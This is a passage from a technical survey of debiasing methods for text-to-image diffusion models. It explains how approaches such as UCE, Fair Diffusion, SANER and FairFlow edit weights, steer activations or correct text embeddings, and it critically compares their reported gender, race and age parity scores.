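Σ over edited concepts ‖W′cᵢ − vᵢ‖² + Σ over protected concepts ‖W′cⱼ − Wcⱼ‖²

This also has a closed-form solution, as long as the vectors on the two lists together span every dimension. UCE adds the coordinate axes to the protected list to guarantee this. If the protected list contains only the axes, UCE reduces to TIME.

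In the two-dimensional case, suppose the developer protects the similar word at (0.8, 0.6) and gives the axes a weight of 0.1. That word now shifts by 0.07 instead of 0.36, and the edited word still reaches (1, 0.40). But the protection also moves an unlisted word at (0, 1), which TIME left in place, to (0, 0.58). Real embeddings have far more dimensions, which leaves more room to avoid such side effects, but the developer still has to think of the right words to protect. UCE's published code comes with a list of 225 professions.

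UCE also sets the strength of an edit differently. The destination for "doctor" is

v = W(c + α₁a₁ + … + αₚaₚ)

where each a is the vector for an attribute word, such as "male" and "female" or the names of several races. No formula gives the right values of α, so the program finds them by repeated measurement:

1. It generates images for every occupation still on the edit list and labels them with CLIP.
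2. If an occupation's shares are all within 5 percentage points of the target, it moves that occupation to the protected list.
3. For the others, it sets each α in proportion to the gap between the current share and the target share.
4. It computes new weights and starts again, until the edit list is empty.

The target can be any set of shares. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) lists not needing to sample images as an advantage of UCE. This holds for erasing a concept, where the destination is known in advance, but reducing bias requires new images in every round of the loop.

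Gandikota and colleagues tested UCE on Stable Diffusion with 36 occupations and 250 images for each, using the same score that Orgad and colleagues had used. UCE lowered the average score from 0.67 to 0.22. TIME lowered it to 0.44, while Concept Algebra and Debias-VL, which alter the prompt's representation, lowered it to 0.43 and 0.55. TIME with UCE's protected list lowered it to 0.31, so the list accounts for somewhat more than half of UCE's improvement over TIME.

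A score of 0.22 means that the average occupation was 11 percentage points away from an even split, although the loop is supposed to stop at 5. Chance explains little of this, since a balanced model would score about 0.05 with 250 images. Only 10 of the 36 occupations ended within 5 points, and three that had started close to parity got worse. "Counselor" started 3 points from parity, so the loop should have protected it in the first round, but its score rose from 0.06 to 0.40. This is most likely because protection is one term in a sum of squares, which other edits can outweigh, though the validation images may also have given a misleading share.

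For race, Gandikota and colleagues show sample images but don't report each group's share, because they considered automatic labels too unreliable. They also warn about combinations of race and gender. Men appeared in 48 of 100 images of "a black person" and 96 of 100 images of "a native american person", so an edit that raises the share of Native Americans may also raise the share of men.

Too many edits to the matrices also degrade the images. Erasing artists' styles with the same formula raised the FID only from 14.5 to 15.1 after 100 erasures, but to 72.4 after 500. A model with 100 erased styles, moderated nudity and debiased occupations scored 0.27 on gender, only slightly worse than the 0.22 of the model with the gender edits alone.

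Later work such as *ACE* (2025) tries to limit the side effects better by using a null-space projection to keep its changes out of directions that other concepts use. *ACE* tests this on UCE's occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) still uses UCE as a baseline and describes it as applicable to any model with linear cross-attention projections. Diffusion transformers such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 fit this condition poorly because UCE's formula needs one fixed vector c for each word, and the text vectors in these models change from layer to layer.

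### Editing through the last token

Editing a whole prompt changes the output for several tokens, and each change can affect other prompts. In *MIST*, Yesiltepe, Akdemir and Yanardag (2024) edit the cross-attention matrices of Stable Diffusion 1.5 using only the end-of-text token. CLIP's text encoder processes text from left to right, so only the tokens at the end can reflect the whole prompt. When they inserted this token from "a woman with lipstick" into the embedding of "a woman", the picture gained lipstick and otherwise stayed nearly the same. *ReFACT* (2023) had already tested a version of TIME that edits only this token, as part of a comparison.

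MIST minimises

‖W′c_g − W′c_s‖² + λ‖W′ − W‖²

where c_s is the end token of "a CEO" and c_g that of "a female CEO". TIME fixes a destination in advance, whereas here both outputs depend on the new matrix. The edit draws them together, and if the two vectors are equally long, they approach their midpoint. The word "female" still has its own token, which keeps the two prompts distinct. For combinations of attributes, MIST adds one such difference for each combination, such as "an old Asian female CEO", and adjusts them all in one process. It stops when CLIP finds equal shares in 200 generated images.

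On nine occupations, with 1,000 images each, the average gender score fell from 0.86 to 0.14. Yesiltepe and colleagues list 0.28 for UCE and 0.38 for TIME, but their figures for both methods match those of Gandikota and colleagues to two decimals for all nine occupations. Those figures probably don't come from a new run with the same prompts and number of images, so the lead over UCE is less certain than it looks. The drop in the average score doesn't depend on this comparison.

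Bar charts based on 500 images each show the results for pairs of attributes, such as gender and race, and for triples, such as gender, race and age. Most show roughly equal shares, but Yesiltepe and colleagues advise caution about race because CLIP assigned the labels.

They also measured how much the edit changed pictures of occupations it was not meant to affect. For each occupation, they generated 250 images with the same seeds before and after the edit and compared the pixels. MIST changed the pictures least for eight of nine occupations, and UCE changed them least for "farmer". In several cases the difference between methods was small, such as 81.8 against 83.7 for "hairdresser", with standard deviations above 40. Pixel differences also don't show whether the background or the person's gender changed, so they are a weak measure of whether bias has spread to other occupations.

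The method relies on CLIP's last token to represent the whole prompt. T5, which Stable Diffusion 3 uses alongside CLIP, processes text in both directions, so its last token is no more likely than any other token to represent the whole prompt.

### Adding attention instead of changing weights

Spill-over can also occur within a single picture. *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares earlier methods using the prompt "face of successful man with his house". UCE and a steering method produced more Black and Indian men, but they also changed the houses, some of which looked poorer or more run-down, and this introduced a new stereotype.

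Their own method, Entanglement-Free Attention, leaves the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5 as they are and attaches a small network to some of its cross-attention layers. For each image, the program first draws a category at random, say "female". The added network, which has three convolutional layers, takes the forming image as input and computes extra attention scores for the words that describe the drawn category. The layer then calculates

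softmax([QKᵀ/√d, extra scores]) · [V, V_female]

Square brackets join the two sets of scores and the two sets of values. The image takes on features of "female" where the extra scores are high, and the original prompt dominates where they are low.

The extra scores therefore have to be high on people and low everywhere else. To train the network for "female", Park and colleagues generated pictures of women and used a segmentation program to mark the people in them. They then trained it on two situations:

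- With a noisy picture of a woman and the prompt "female person", nothing needs changing, so the loss penalises any extra attention.
- With the same picture and a prompt for a man, the network has to restore the woman. The loss measures errors only inside the marked area and penalises extra attention outside it.

At generation, the program no longer needs the marked areas.

The evaluation used 36 occupations with 160 images each. Some prompts named only the occupation, and others added a suitable background, such as a hospital for a nurse. The skew score is based on the category furthest from an equal share, and runs from 0 when all categories are equally common to 1 when every image falls in one category. For two genders, it equals the score used in the TIME and UCE studies. The last row of the table instead compares images before and after the gender fix for about 15,000 everyday captions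 of scenes without people, where an ideal fix would change nothing.

| | Original model | UCE | Entanglement-Free Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender skew, occupation only | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Gender skew, with background | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| Race skew, occupation only | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Race skew, with background | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| Gender and race combined, occupation only | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
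| Gender and race combined, with background | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Change in scenes without people (FID) | – | 11.65 | 0.23 |

With 160 images, a balanced model would score about 0.06 on gender by chance, so by CLIP's labels no measurable gender skew remained. Interpret Diffusion, a steering method, was the best of the other baselines and scored 0.26 on occupation-only prompts. A method that fine-tunes the text encoder scored 0.48.

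UCE's effect weakened when the prompt included a background, which suggests that the edit is tied to short prompts like those used to tune it. Its gender edit also altered pictures without people, as the overlap rule would predict, because every prompt passes through the edited matrices. The added attention avoids this because it responds to the image rather than to the words alone.

Park and colleagues' method also kept people's surroundings closer to the original than UCE did. They compared the backgrounds before and after using the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when two pictures are more alike. On prompts with backgrounds, the ratio was 29.7 for their method and 16.8 for UCE. The marked areas explain only part of this advantage. Training without them lowered the ratio on occupation-only prompts from 32.5 to 29.3, still well above UCE's 21.0.

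These results are limited to two genders and four races (White, Black, Asian and Indian), and each further category needs its own training pictures. CLIP labelled the images, and its text encoder also supplies the vectors for the added attributes, so confirmation from a second classifier would be valuable. The random draw is also made regardless of the prompt, so a request for "a female nurse" could draw "male". A working product would need a rule for prompts that already name the attribute.

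## Can the backbone be steered without changing its weights?

The backbone can be steered without changing its weights by altering the signals that pass through it while it generates an image. For example, the program can push some of the images towards "female" and stop when the correction is no longer wanted. The simplest version needs no training because it reuses the noise predictions that the backbone already makes.

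### Steering the noise prediction

Classifier-free guidance pushes the prediction away from the empty prompt and towards the user's prompt. In Fair Diffusion, a method first released in 2023, Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness*, add a second push γ:

guided prediction = ε(∅) + w · [ε(prompt) − ε(∅)] + γ

For each image, the program draws "female" or "male" at random. If it draws "female", γ points towards the backbone's prediction for "female person" and away from its prediction for "male person". Leaving out a filter that keeps only the largest changes, this amounts to

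γ = s · [ε("female person") − ε("male person")]

where s sets the strength. If the program draws "male", the sign flips. A 50% chance of each aims for parity, and other chances give other targets. A lookup table tells the program which prompts, such as "firefighter", need the extra push.

Friedrich and colleagues generated 250 images for each of about 150 occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.5, then generated them again from the same seeds with Fair Diffusion. They grouped the occupations by whether men or women were the majority in matching training images. In the original output, the median share of women was well outside a band of 46% to 54% for both groups. With Fair Diffusion, both medians fell inside it, and the composition of the images mostly stayed the same. Individual occupations still varied, but 250 images are too few to tell whether a particular occupation meets the standard,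 because the margin of error is about 6 points and the band allows only 4 on either side of 50%. "Dishwasher" was an outlier, probably because the word also means a machine.

The method also works for more than two categories. Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated mostly people aged 20 to 39, but with guidance it generated about equal shares of people under 20, 20 to 39, and 40 or over.

### Adapters that switch on at random

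Fair Diffusion needs four noise predictions per step for a binary attribute, where ordinary guidance needs two. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DebiasDiff*, avoid the extra predictions by training small adapters to produce the push. Each category has its own adapter, which consists of two vectors, p and q, for every cross-attention layer it is attached to. A layer that used to compute Wx now computes

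Wx + (q·x)p

Training needs no photographs or labels. The adapter for "female" learns to turn the model's prediction for a prompt such as "CEO" into a blend that the unmodified model supplies:

ε(CEO) + η · [ε(female) − ε(CEO)]

With η = 1, the value used in the experiments, the occupation term cancels out and the adapter learns to match the prediction for "female". Training can also use an empty prompt, so that the same adapter works for every occupation.

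When DebiasDiff generates an image, a "distribution indicator" samples a category from the target distribution and switches on that category's adapter. This is a borderline case of steering because the program adds the adapter to the layer's matrix, which changes the weights, but only for that image. Changing the target distribution over the same categories requires no further training.

On Stable Diffusion 2.1, with 100 images for each of 100 occupations, the parity distance for gender fell from 0.424 to 0.003. For a target of 20% men and 80% women, it fell from 0.847 to 0.005. Racial balance improved less, with the distance falling from 0.384 to 0.095. The gender figure of 0.003 presumably describes all 10,000 images pooled together, since even a perfectly balanced model would average about 0.06 on 100 images. In a pooled score, an excess of male mechanics can cancel out an excess of female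 nurses. The sample grids show single occupations becoming more balanced, such as nurses going from 3 men and 12 women to 7 men and 8 women, but each grid holds only 15 images.

Jiang and colleagues also report that adapters trained on version 2.1 work almost as well on versions 1.4 and 1.5. This is surprising because a text vector has 1,024 numbers in version 2.1 and 768 in version 1.5.

### Steering the U-Net's bottleneck

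Researchers call the activations at the U-Net's narrowest point the h-space. Each activation h summarises the forming picture, and earlier work found that some directions in this space correspond to traits such as gender or age. Steering then takes a single addition at each step:

h′ = h + α · d

Here d is the direction for a category and α is the strength. Interpret Diffusion, one of the baselines in Park and colleagues' tests, finds d by generating pictures of, say, "a female doctor" and learning the vector that best helps the backbone denoise them when the prompt says only "a doctor". *Balancing Act* instead computes a new direction at each step. It trains a small network to predict the attribute from h, using labels from an existing classifier, and then moves h in the direction that brings the predicted shares in a batch of images closer to the target.

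A direction found this way can affect other traits besides the intended one, because each number in h helps represent many things. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) tries to separate these traits with a sparse autoencoder. This network rewrites h as a long list of features, allows only a few (k) to be active at once, and learns to rebuild h from those few. Ideally, each feature then represents one recognisable thing.

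The method, called DiffLens, runs a set of sample images through the backbone and uses gradients to estimate how strongly each feature influences an attribute. It then adjusts only the highest-scoring features during generation. The search needs to run only once per model because the features keep their meaning across denoising steps. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DiffLens reduced the parity distance from 0.56 to 0.05 for gender and from 0.75 to 0.05 for age, but only from 0.56 to 0.40 for race.

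### Letting the model's own clusters define the groups

All of these methods need someone to name the categories. Vardhana, Lolla and Biswas (2025) try to avoid this in *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. To check whether groups separate in h-space on their own, they first generated 2,000 faces and split the activations into two clusters, but the clusters did not match CLIP's classification of the faces as men or women. A trait can therefore have a usable direction in h-space without forming a separate cluster there.

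Their method, SelfDebias, works around this in four steps:

1. It generates 2,000 images from one prompt and trains a small network to predict, from h, the CLIP vector of the finished image.
2. It clusters the predicted vectors, choosing the number of clusters that separates them best, and can then split large clusters further.
3. During generation, it estimates how strongly each image in a batch belongs to each cluster and averages the results to get the batch's shares P.
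4. It moves the activations along the gradient that lowers the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σⱼ Pⱼ log(Pⱼ / Uⱼ), where U is the target. The divergence is zero when the shares match.

If applied to a single image instead of a batch, the same formula would favour a picture that belongs equally to every cluster, which for gender means an androgynous face.

With two clusters, which matched men and women, the parity distance for gender fell from 0.317 to 0.009, and the FID improved slightly, from 72.4 to 70.5. For comparison, *Balancing Act* reports parity distances of 0.024 for its own method and 0.227 for Fair Diffusion, which performed much better in its own study. Clusters found with the prompt "a photo of a person" also reduced gender bias for occupations. On the score used for TIME and UCE, where zero is parity, the result fell from 0.86 to 0.06 for librarians and from 0.78 to 0.18 for doctors.

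With more clusters, race improved from 0.387 to 0.237 and age from 0.488 to 0.272. *Balancing Act*, which uses labels, reached 0.188 for race and 0.194 for age. The FID worsened to 87.1.

Equal shares of each cluster need not mean equal treatment of any group that people care about. In the face experiment, for example, one cluster contained mostly men, one contained people with darker skin, one contained people with Asian features, and two were mixed. These clusters don't divide people by a single attribute, so it is hard to say what equal shares of them would achieve.

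The target also depends on how the clustering happens to turn out. A cluster produced by d successive splits gets a weight of 1/(d + 1). Suppose all the men stay in one cluster while the women are split once into three. The weights are then 1, ½, ½ and ½, so the "uniform" target becomes 40% men and 60% women.

Vardhana and colleagues present it as a strength that the method can be applied to prompts without an obvious bias. For "a peaceful moment", 20 of 32 original images showed no people, and steering reduced this to 16. This skew is not a social bias, however, because an empty landscape harms nobody. They acknowledge that clusters may not match concepts people recognise, and that the method can balance only what the model already generates. The second limit is more serious for fairness, since a group that the model never generates forms no cluster and so gets no share of the steered images.

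The clusters are still useful despite this objection. Balancing them narrowed the measured gaps in gender, race and age, and clustering can reveal a skew that nobody thought to list. SelfDebias also accepts unequal targets, so a developer could inspect the clusters, keep those that correspond to real groups and choose a target share for each. But that would bring back the human definition of bias that the method was meant to avoid.

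### Which layers should be steered?

Nobody had shown that the bottleneck, though convenient, was the best place to intervene. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) searched Stable Diffusion 1.5 for the layers that determine attributes the prompt leaves open. They generated images from prompts such as "a photo of a person", labelled them with a classifier, and recorded the activations after every attention layer. For each layer and denoising step, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict the label from the activations.

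Probes after self-attention layers predicted gender more accurately than probes after cross-attention layers, and accuracy peaked near the middle of the U-Net. Zaleska and colleagues explain that cross-attention brings in information from the prompt, but "a photo of a person" doesn't specify gender. The random starting noise contains weak, unrelated hints of gender, perhaps long hair in one place and lipstick in another, and self-attention makes them consistent.

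A probe shows only that a layer contains the information. To test whether changing the layer changes the picture, Implicit Choice-Modification adds the probe's direction to the activations of two to four selected self-attention layers. In a direct comparison, steering was applied to the same network blocks after either self-attention or cross-attention.

| Parity distance | Original model | After cross-attention | After self-attention |
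|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Age | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| Race | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

This is good evidence for self-attention when the intervention is a fixed direction, but it doesn't settle which layers are best for trained modules. When Zaleska and colleagues fine-tuned the layers instead, neither kind of layer came close to parity, and cross-attention did better for age and race. Jiang and colleagues found a clear advantage for cross-attention. The parity distance for gender and race combined was 0.047 with adapters on the cross-attention layers, compared with 0.158 with adapters on the other layers and 0.165 with adapters on all layers. Their adapters are trained on predictions for explicit words such as "female", and the words of a prompt enter a U-Net through cross-attention. So the best layer may depend on whether a method shifts an attribute the model already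 sets on its own or trains the model to generate images as though the prompt had named a category.

Steering only a few layers mainly helps preserve the original image. In a test unrelated to social bias, Zaleska and colleagues steered 100 SDXL images of "the USA president" towards Barack Obama. Steering all 70 self-attention layers succeeded in 91% of images but altered them heavily. Steering the 20 layers with the best probes succeeded in 83% and kept the images closer to the originals, while steering 20 random layers succeeded in 51%.

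### Working through cross-attention values

Lee and Kim (2026), in *DebFilter*, don't select a layer. They use all 16 cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 2.1 to calculate one correction. They run "a person who works as a doctor" alongside a version that names a woman. In each layer, they ask what value vector v the token "doctor" would need for the first prompt to give the second prompt's output:

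minimise Σᵢ ‖aᵢ · v − (targetᵢ − contribution of the other tokensᵢ)‖²

The sum runs over image positions i, and aᵢ is the attention that position i pays to "doctor". This gives a separate answer for every layer. A second least-squares fit finds the single token vector c that comes closest to producing all of these values through the layers' own matrices W:

minimise Σ over layers ‖Wc − v‖²

The offset is the difference between c and the original vector. Lee and Kim calculate it over the first two denoising steps, which fix the coarse structure of the picture, and average it over "CEO", "firefighter" and "driver". During generation, they add the offset to the vector for the occupation word, so the correction comes from the backbone but is applied to the prompt embedding. Subtracting the offset turns women into men. In "a doctor and a nurse", adding it to one word and subtracting it from the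 other reverses the genders of the two people.

The score, which is zero at gender parity, fell from 0.78 to 0.07 for scientists and from 0.95 to 0.05 for nurses, but rose from 0.32 to 0.42 for hairdressers. For doctors, it fell from 0.62 to 0.25, but the correction overshot parity. About 81% of the original doctors were men, and the offset turned 53% of these men into women, leaving about 38% men. A developer therefore has to measure each occupation's starting share before deciding how many images to treat. On SDXL, the average share of the more common gender fell from 83% to 62%, still well above the ideal of 50%.

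EquiSteer, by Gaintseva and colleagues, instead adds vectors to cross-attention activations. It computes the vectors in advance and adapts their strength to each image, so it doesn't need a batch. A gate checks the prompt and skips the correction if the user has already specified the attribute, which Park and colleagues' random draw doesn't do.

### Steering diffusion transformers

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 have neither the bottleneck nor separate cross-attention, so for FairFlow, Chen and colleagues used causal tracing to find another place to intervene. They generated two images with the same seed and two prompts that differed only in the attribute, such as "male doctor" and "female doctor". They then repeated the first run, but at one layer replaced the output for the image tokens with the output from the second run. If the picture moved towards the second image, the layer evidently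 carried the difference. They made the replacement only in the early part of generation and averaged the results over prompt pairs for gender and race.

Layers 2, 18, 26 and 54 stood out in FLUX.1-dev, as did layers 0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22 in Stable Diffusion 3. But the measure was overall visual similarity, so a layer that controls pose or layout could also score highly. Chen and colleagues describe the earliest of these layers as setting the coarse structure.

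FairFlow learns one vector per selected layer for each category. Training rewards vectors that make the layer's activations and the model's final prediction resemble those produced by the prompt that names the category, and penalises long vectors. During the early steps of generation, FairFlow adds the vectors to the image tokens and rescales the tokens to their original length.

The fairness score here ranges from 0, when every image falls in one category, to 1, when the images are split equally among the categories. The test covered 100 occupations with six images each.

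| Fairness score | Gender | Race | Gender and race combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, original | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| FLUX.1-dev, FairFlow | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, original | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, random layers | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, FairFlow | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.49 |

FairFlow may be closer to gender parity than the 70/30 split that its score of 0.60 corresponds to. The very low starting values suggest that the score is an average over occupations, in which case even a perfectly balanced model would score only about 0.69 with six images per occupation. A test with more images per occupation would show whether FairFlow is closer to parity.

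Steering randomly chosen layers achieved most of the improvement, so the choice of layer helps but matters less than how the vectors are made. When Chen and colleagues replaced the learned vector with the plain difference between the two runs, the gender score stayed at 0.09. FairFlow adds almost no generation time, and its prompt-matching scores stayed close to the original model's. However, image quality on Stable Diffusion 3 dropped noticeably when FairFlow corrected gender and race together.

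FairFlow changed only the image tokens, but this also affected the text. In Stable Diffusion 3, the text vectors for a neutral prompt drift towards those for the stereotyped prompt early in generation, because text and image tokens attend to each other. With FairFlow, they moved towards the opposite prompt instead.

### The case for changing two parts together

Mansi, Kori and Leofante (2026), in *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs*, argue against correcting the backbone or the text encoder alone. The backbone has learned to work with a particular text encoder, so changing only one can leave them mismatched and produce pictures that don't show the requested occupation. In their test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the methods that changed only one part, including UCE and Interpret Diffusion, reduced the imbalance but produced more of these failures.

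CO-ALIGN fine-tunes weights in both the text encoder and the backbone's cross-attention, so it is not steering. It measures how closely "nurse" is related to "male nurse" and "female nurse" in each part. In the text encoder, closeness is the similarity of their vectors. In the backbone, it is the overlap between the attention weights that matter most for each concept. Training then makes "nurse" equally close to both, first in the encoder and then in the backbone.

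Mansi and colleagues used the same test as the DiffLens study, with 500 images for each of four occupations and labels from FairFace. Zaleska and colleagues followed the same protocol, so the results can be compared. The first three columns show the parity distance, and the last shows the FID after the gender fix.

| | Gender | Age | Race | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 120 |
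| UCE | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 133 |
| *Balancing Act* | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 152 |
| Interpret Diffusion | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 129 |
| DiffLens | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 113 |
| Implicit Choice-Modification | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 122 |
| CO-ALIGN | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 99 |

A balanced model would have a distance of about 0.03 by chance alone, so CO-ALIGN is close to parity on all three attributes. The steering methods come close on gender or age, but none comes close on race. However, this ranking is based on only four occupations, and both later studies copied most of the results for competing methods instead of rerunning them.

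The argument about mismatched parts is also less certain for newer models. CO-ALIGN has not been adapted to diffusion transformers, and FairFlow's test showed that in these models the text vectors follow a correction made to the image.

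## Can the text encoder be corrected?

The text encoder has fewer parameters than the backbone and runs only once per image, before denoising begins. Applying a correction there takes little compute, and the correction affects every denoising step through the prompt embedding. Most of the tests below use Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1, which were all released in 2022 and each have a single CLIP text encoder.

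### Removing the gender direction

The simplest approach treats gender as a direction in the encoder's vector space and removes it. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, took this idea from research on word vectors. They encode prompts such as "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man" and use the resulting vectors as the columns of a matrix U. The matrix

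P = I − U(UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀ

then removes the part of any vector that is a combination of those columns. This operation is called a projection, and it requires no training and no images.

A case with two dimensions shows the effect. Let the first number stand for the occupation and the second for gender, with positive values for women. "Doctor" is at (1, −0.3), so it leans towards men, and "female doctor" is at (1, 0.8). If U has the single column (0, 1), then

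P = [1, 0; 0, 1] − [0, 0; 0, 1] = [1, 0; 0, 0]

This matrix sends both prompts to (1, 0). That removes the lean towards men, but it also removes the meaning of the word "female", so the backbone would draw the same picture for both prompts given the same seed. The formula also doesn't determine how often the backbone draws a woman for (1, 0), so it might never draw one.

For image generation, Chuang and colleagues wanted to balance gender information rather than delete it, so they used a softer version. It starts from pairs of prompts such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor", with vectors zᵢ and zⱼ. For a prompt with the original vector z₀, the corrected vector z minimises

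‖z − z₀‖² + (λ/n) Σ (z·zᵢ − z·zⱼ)²

where n is the number of pairs. The second term is zero when z is equally similar to both members of every pair. The solution is a single matrix that multiplies the vector of any prompt:

z = (I + (λ/n) Σ (zᵢ − zⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ)ᵀ)⁻¹ z₀

With λ = 500, the average distance between the male and female versions of an occupation shrank from 0.56 to 0.14 for the 80 occupations used to compute the matrix, and from 0.54 to 0.16 for 20 others. If the gender coordinate in the example shrank to a quarter of its size, "doctor" would move to (1, −0.075) and "female doctor" to (1, 0.2), so explicitly asking for a female doctor would still have an effect, but only a weak one.

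On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the matrix reduced bias modestly. When people labelled the images for the 20 unseen occupations, the parity distance fell from 0.47 to 0.37 for gender and from 0.72 to 0.59 for race.

*SANER* (Hirota, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 on prompts that specify a gender, such as "A photo of a female doctor", and had people label the images. The original model always drew the requested gender. With Chuang and colleagues' method, it did so for only 58% of the requests for women and 79% of the requests for men. If the method had erased gender completely, both prompts would produce the same mix of people, and the two figures would add up to 100%. They add up to 137%, so some gender information survived.

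Moving a prompt to a neutral position in the encoder's space did not balance the pictures from older versions of Stable Diffusion. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, found that with this method version 1.4 drew a man for 99.6% of the prompts that named a woman. Neutral prompts also produced almost exclusively one gender. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, saw the same collapse on version 1.5, where the gender bias score, which is zero at parity, rose from 0.67 to 0.98. Yet in the tests for *LightFair*, the method reduced the gender bias of version 2.1 from 0.85 to 0.43. The method evidently doesn't guarantee balanced pictures, because the result depends on what the backbone does with the new vector.

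An earlier paper, *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (2022), avoided correcting embeddings directly because research on word vectors had found gender bias in the distances between supposedly neutralised words. For example, "nurse" can lose its gender component and still lie close to other occupations that people associate with women.

### Leaving explicit prompts alone

Hirota and colleagues designed their own method, SANER, to correct neutral prompts without affecting explicit ones. It leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and adds a small network after the text encoder. Training uses captions of everyday photographs and treats each one as follows:

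1. The program replaces gendered words, so that "A woman is eating salad" becomes "A person is eating salad".
2. The text encoder turns the neutral caption into a vector z, and the small network r adds a correction, which gives h = z + r(z).
3. The program writes one version of the caption for each category, here "A woman is eating salad" and "A man is eating salad", and encodes them without a correction.
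4. Training adjusts r to make h equally similar to all these versions.

The loss for the last step is the standard deviation of the similarities:

loss = √( (1/K) Σ_g (s_g − s̄)² )

Here s_g is the cosine similarity between h and the version for category g, s̄ is the average similarity, and K is the number of categories. If the neutral caption has a similarity of 0.90 with the male version and 0.80 with the female one, the loss is 0.05.

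A second term in the loss protects explicit prompts by penalising any difference between the encoder's vector for the original caption and the corrected vector. Since many original captions mention a man or a woman, the network learns to leave the vectors for such captions nearly unchanged. A third term keeps captions close to the photographs they describe. Nobody has to label the people in the photographs, because the program creates the categories by swapping words. The idea came from an earlier method that adds a learned correction to CLIP's image vectors.

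The first test was image search. Given a query such as "a photo of a doctor", CLIP ranks a collection of photographs by how well they match. The measure, MaxSkew, looks at the first 1,000 results:

MaxSkew = 100 · max_g log(share of category g / (1/K))

On the FairFace photographs, SANER reduced the average gender MaxSkew for occupations from 33.7 to 14.5. For a single query, this would mean that the more common gender's share fell from 70% to 58%. Projection increased the skew slightly, to 37.4. The two protective terms in SANER's loss did not weaken the debiasing in this test, as the skew was 15.0 without them. CLIP's accuracy at recognising objects fell from 65.4% to 58.8% without these terms, but only to 65.2% with them.

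SANER had less effect on race, where the score for occupations fell from 57.4 to 45.7, and very little on age, where it fell from 121.1 to 112.6. The test must have used more than two age categories, because MaxSkew can't exceed 69 with only two. SANER's training captions distinguished only "young" and "old", which may partly explain the small effect on age.

Hirota and colleagues then put the corrected encoder into Stable Diffusion 2.1. The model generated the requested gender every time, and FID on everyday captions hardly changed (28.1 before and 28.7 after). Neutral prompts improved less than in the search test. The parity distance fell from 0.51 to 0.39, compared with 0.47 for projection. The split therefore went from about 86/14 to 78/22, which is still strongly skewed. SANER's loss balances one vector per caption, but the backbone receives a separate vector for every token, so some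 of the skew may pass through the other tokens. The backbone may also restore the skew itself.

### A detector before the correction

SANER applies its correction to every prompt and relies on training to limit the effect. Fair Mapping (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023, *Fair Text-to-Image Diffusion via Fair Mapping*) adds a detector that selects which prompts to correct. The detector finds the closest match to the user's prompt in a list of training prompts, such as "an image of a doctor" and "an image of a male doctor".

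- If even the closest training prompt is too different, the user's prompt bypasses the correction.
- If the closest training prompt names a category, the user's prompt also bypasses it.
- Otherwise, the program replaces the user's prompt with the training prompt and corrects that.

The preprint's pseudocode swaps the last two cases, so implementers should follow the written description. If the detector matches "a doctor reading on a beach" to "an image of a doctor", the replacement removes the beach from the picture. A stricter threshold would keep such details but leave more prompts uncorrected.

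The correction itself, M, consists of eight linear layers. Stacked linear layers are equivalent to a single linear map, so M is the same kind of correction as Chuang and colleagues' matrix, except that training determines its values. Let f be the encoder's vector for "an image of a doctor" and f_g its vector for the version that names category g. M turns these into v and v_g, and training minimises

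(1/(K+1)) · (‖v − f‖² + Σ_g ‖v_g − f_g‖²) + λ · √( (1/K) Σ_g (d_g − d̄)² )

The first part keeps every vector close to its original. The second part is the same standard deviation as in SANER, calculated from distances instead of similarities. Here d_g is the distance between v and v_g, and d̄ is the average of these distances.

Li and colleagues tested Fair Mapping on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 150 occupations and 20 traits that they call emotions, such as "confident" or "gentle". For gender, their score measures how far each gender's share is from one half, so 0.5 is the worst possible value. Fair Mapping lowered the score from 0.45 to 0.36 for occupations and from 0.47 to 0.21 for emotions. This means the average occupation went from about a 95/5 split to 86/14, and the average emotion from 97/3 to 71/29. UCE reached 0.38 for occupations and 0.33 for emotions. The images also matched their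 prompts less well, with CLIPScore for occupations falling from 0.232 to 0.202.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from balancing the distances. When Li and colleagues trained M only to reproduce its input, with no fairness term, the score for occupations still fell to 0.40. That drop is about half of the total improvement. A perfect copy would have changed nothing, so this half presumably comes from copying errors that distort the prompt and happen to make the images more varied.

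### Using images as reference points

SANER and Fair Mapping place a neutral prompt midway between other prompts. *LightFair* places it midway between images. This choice follows from its measurements of skew. With s for the cosine distance between two CLIP vectors, the skew in the text embeddings is

text gap = |s("CEO", "male CEO") − s("CEO", "female CEO")|

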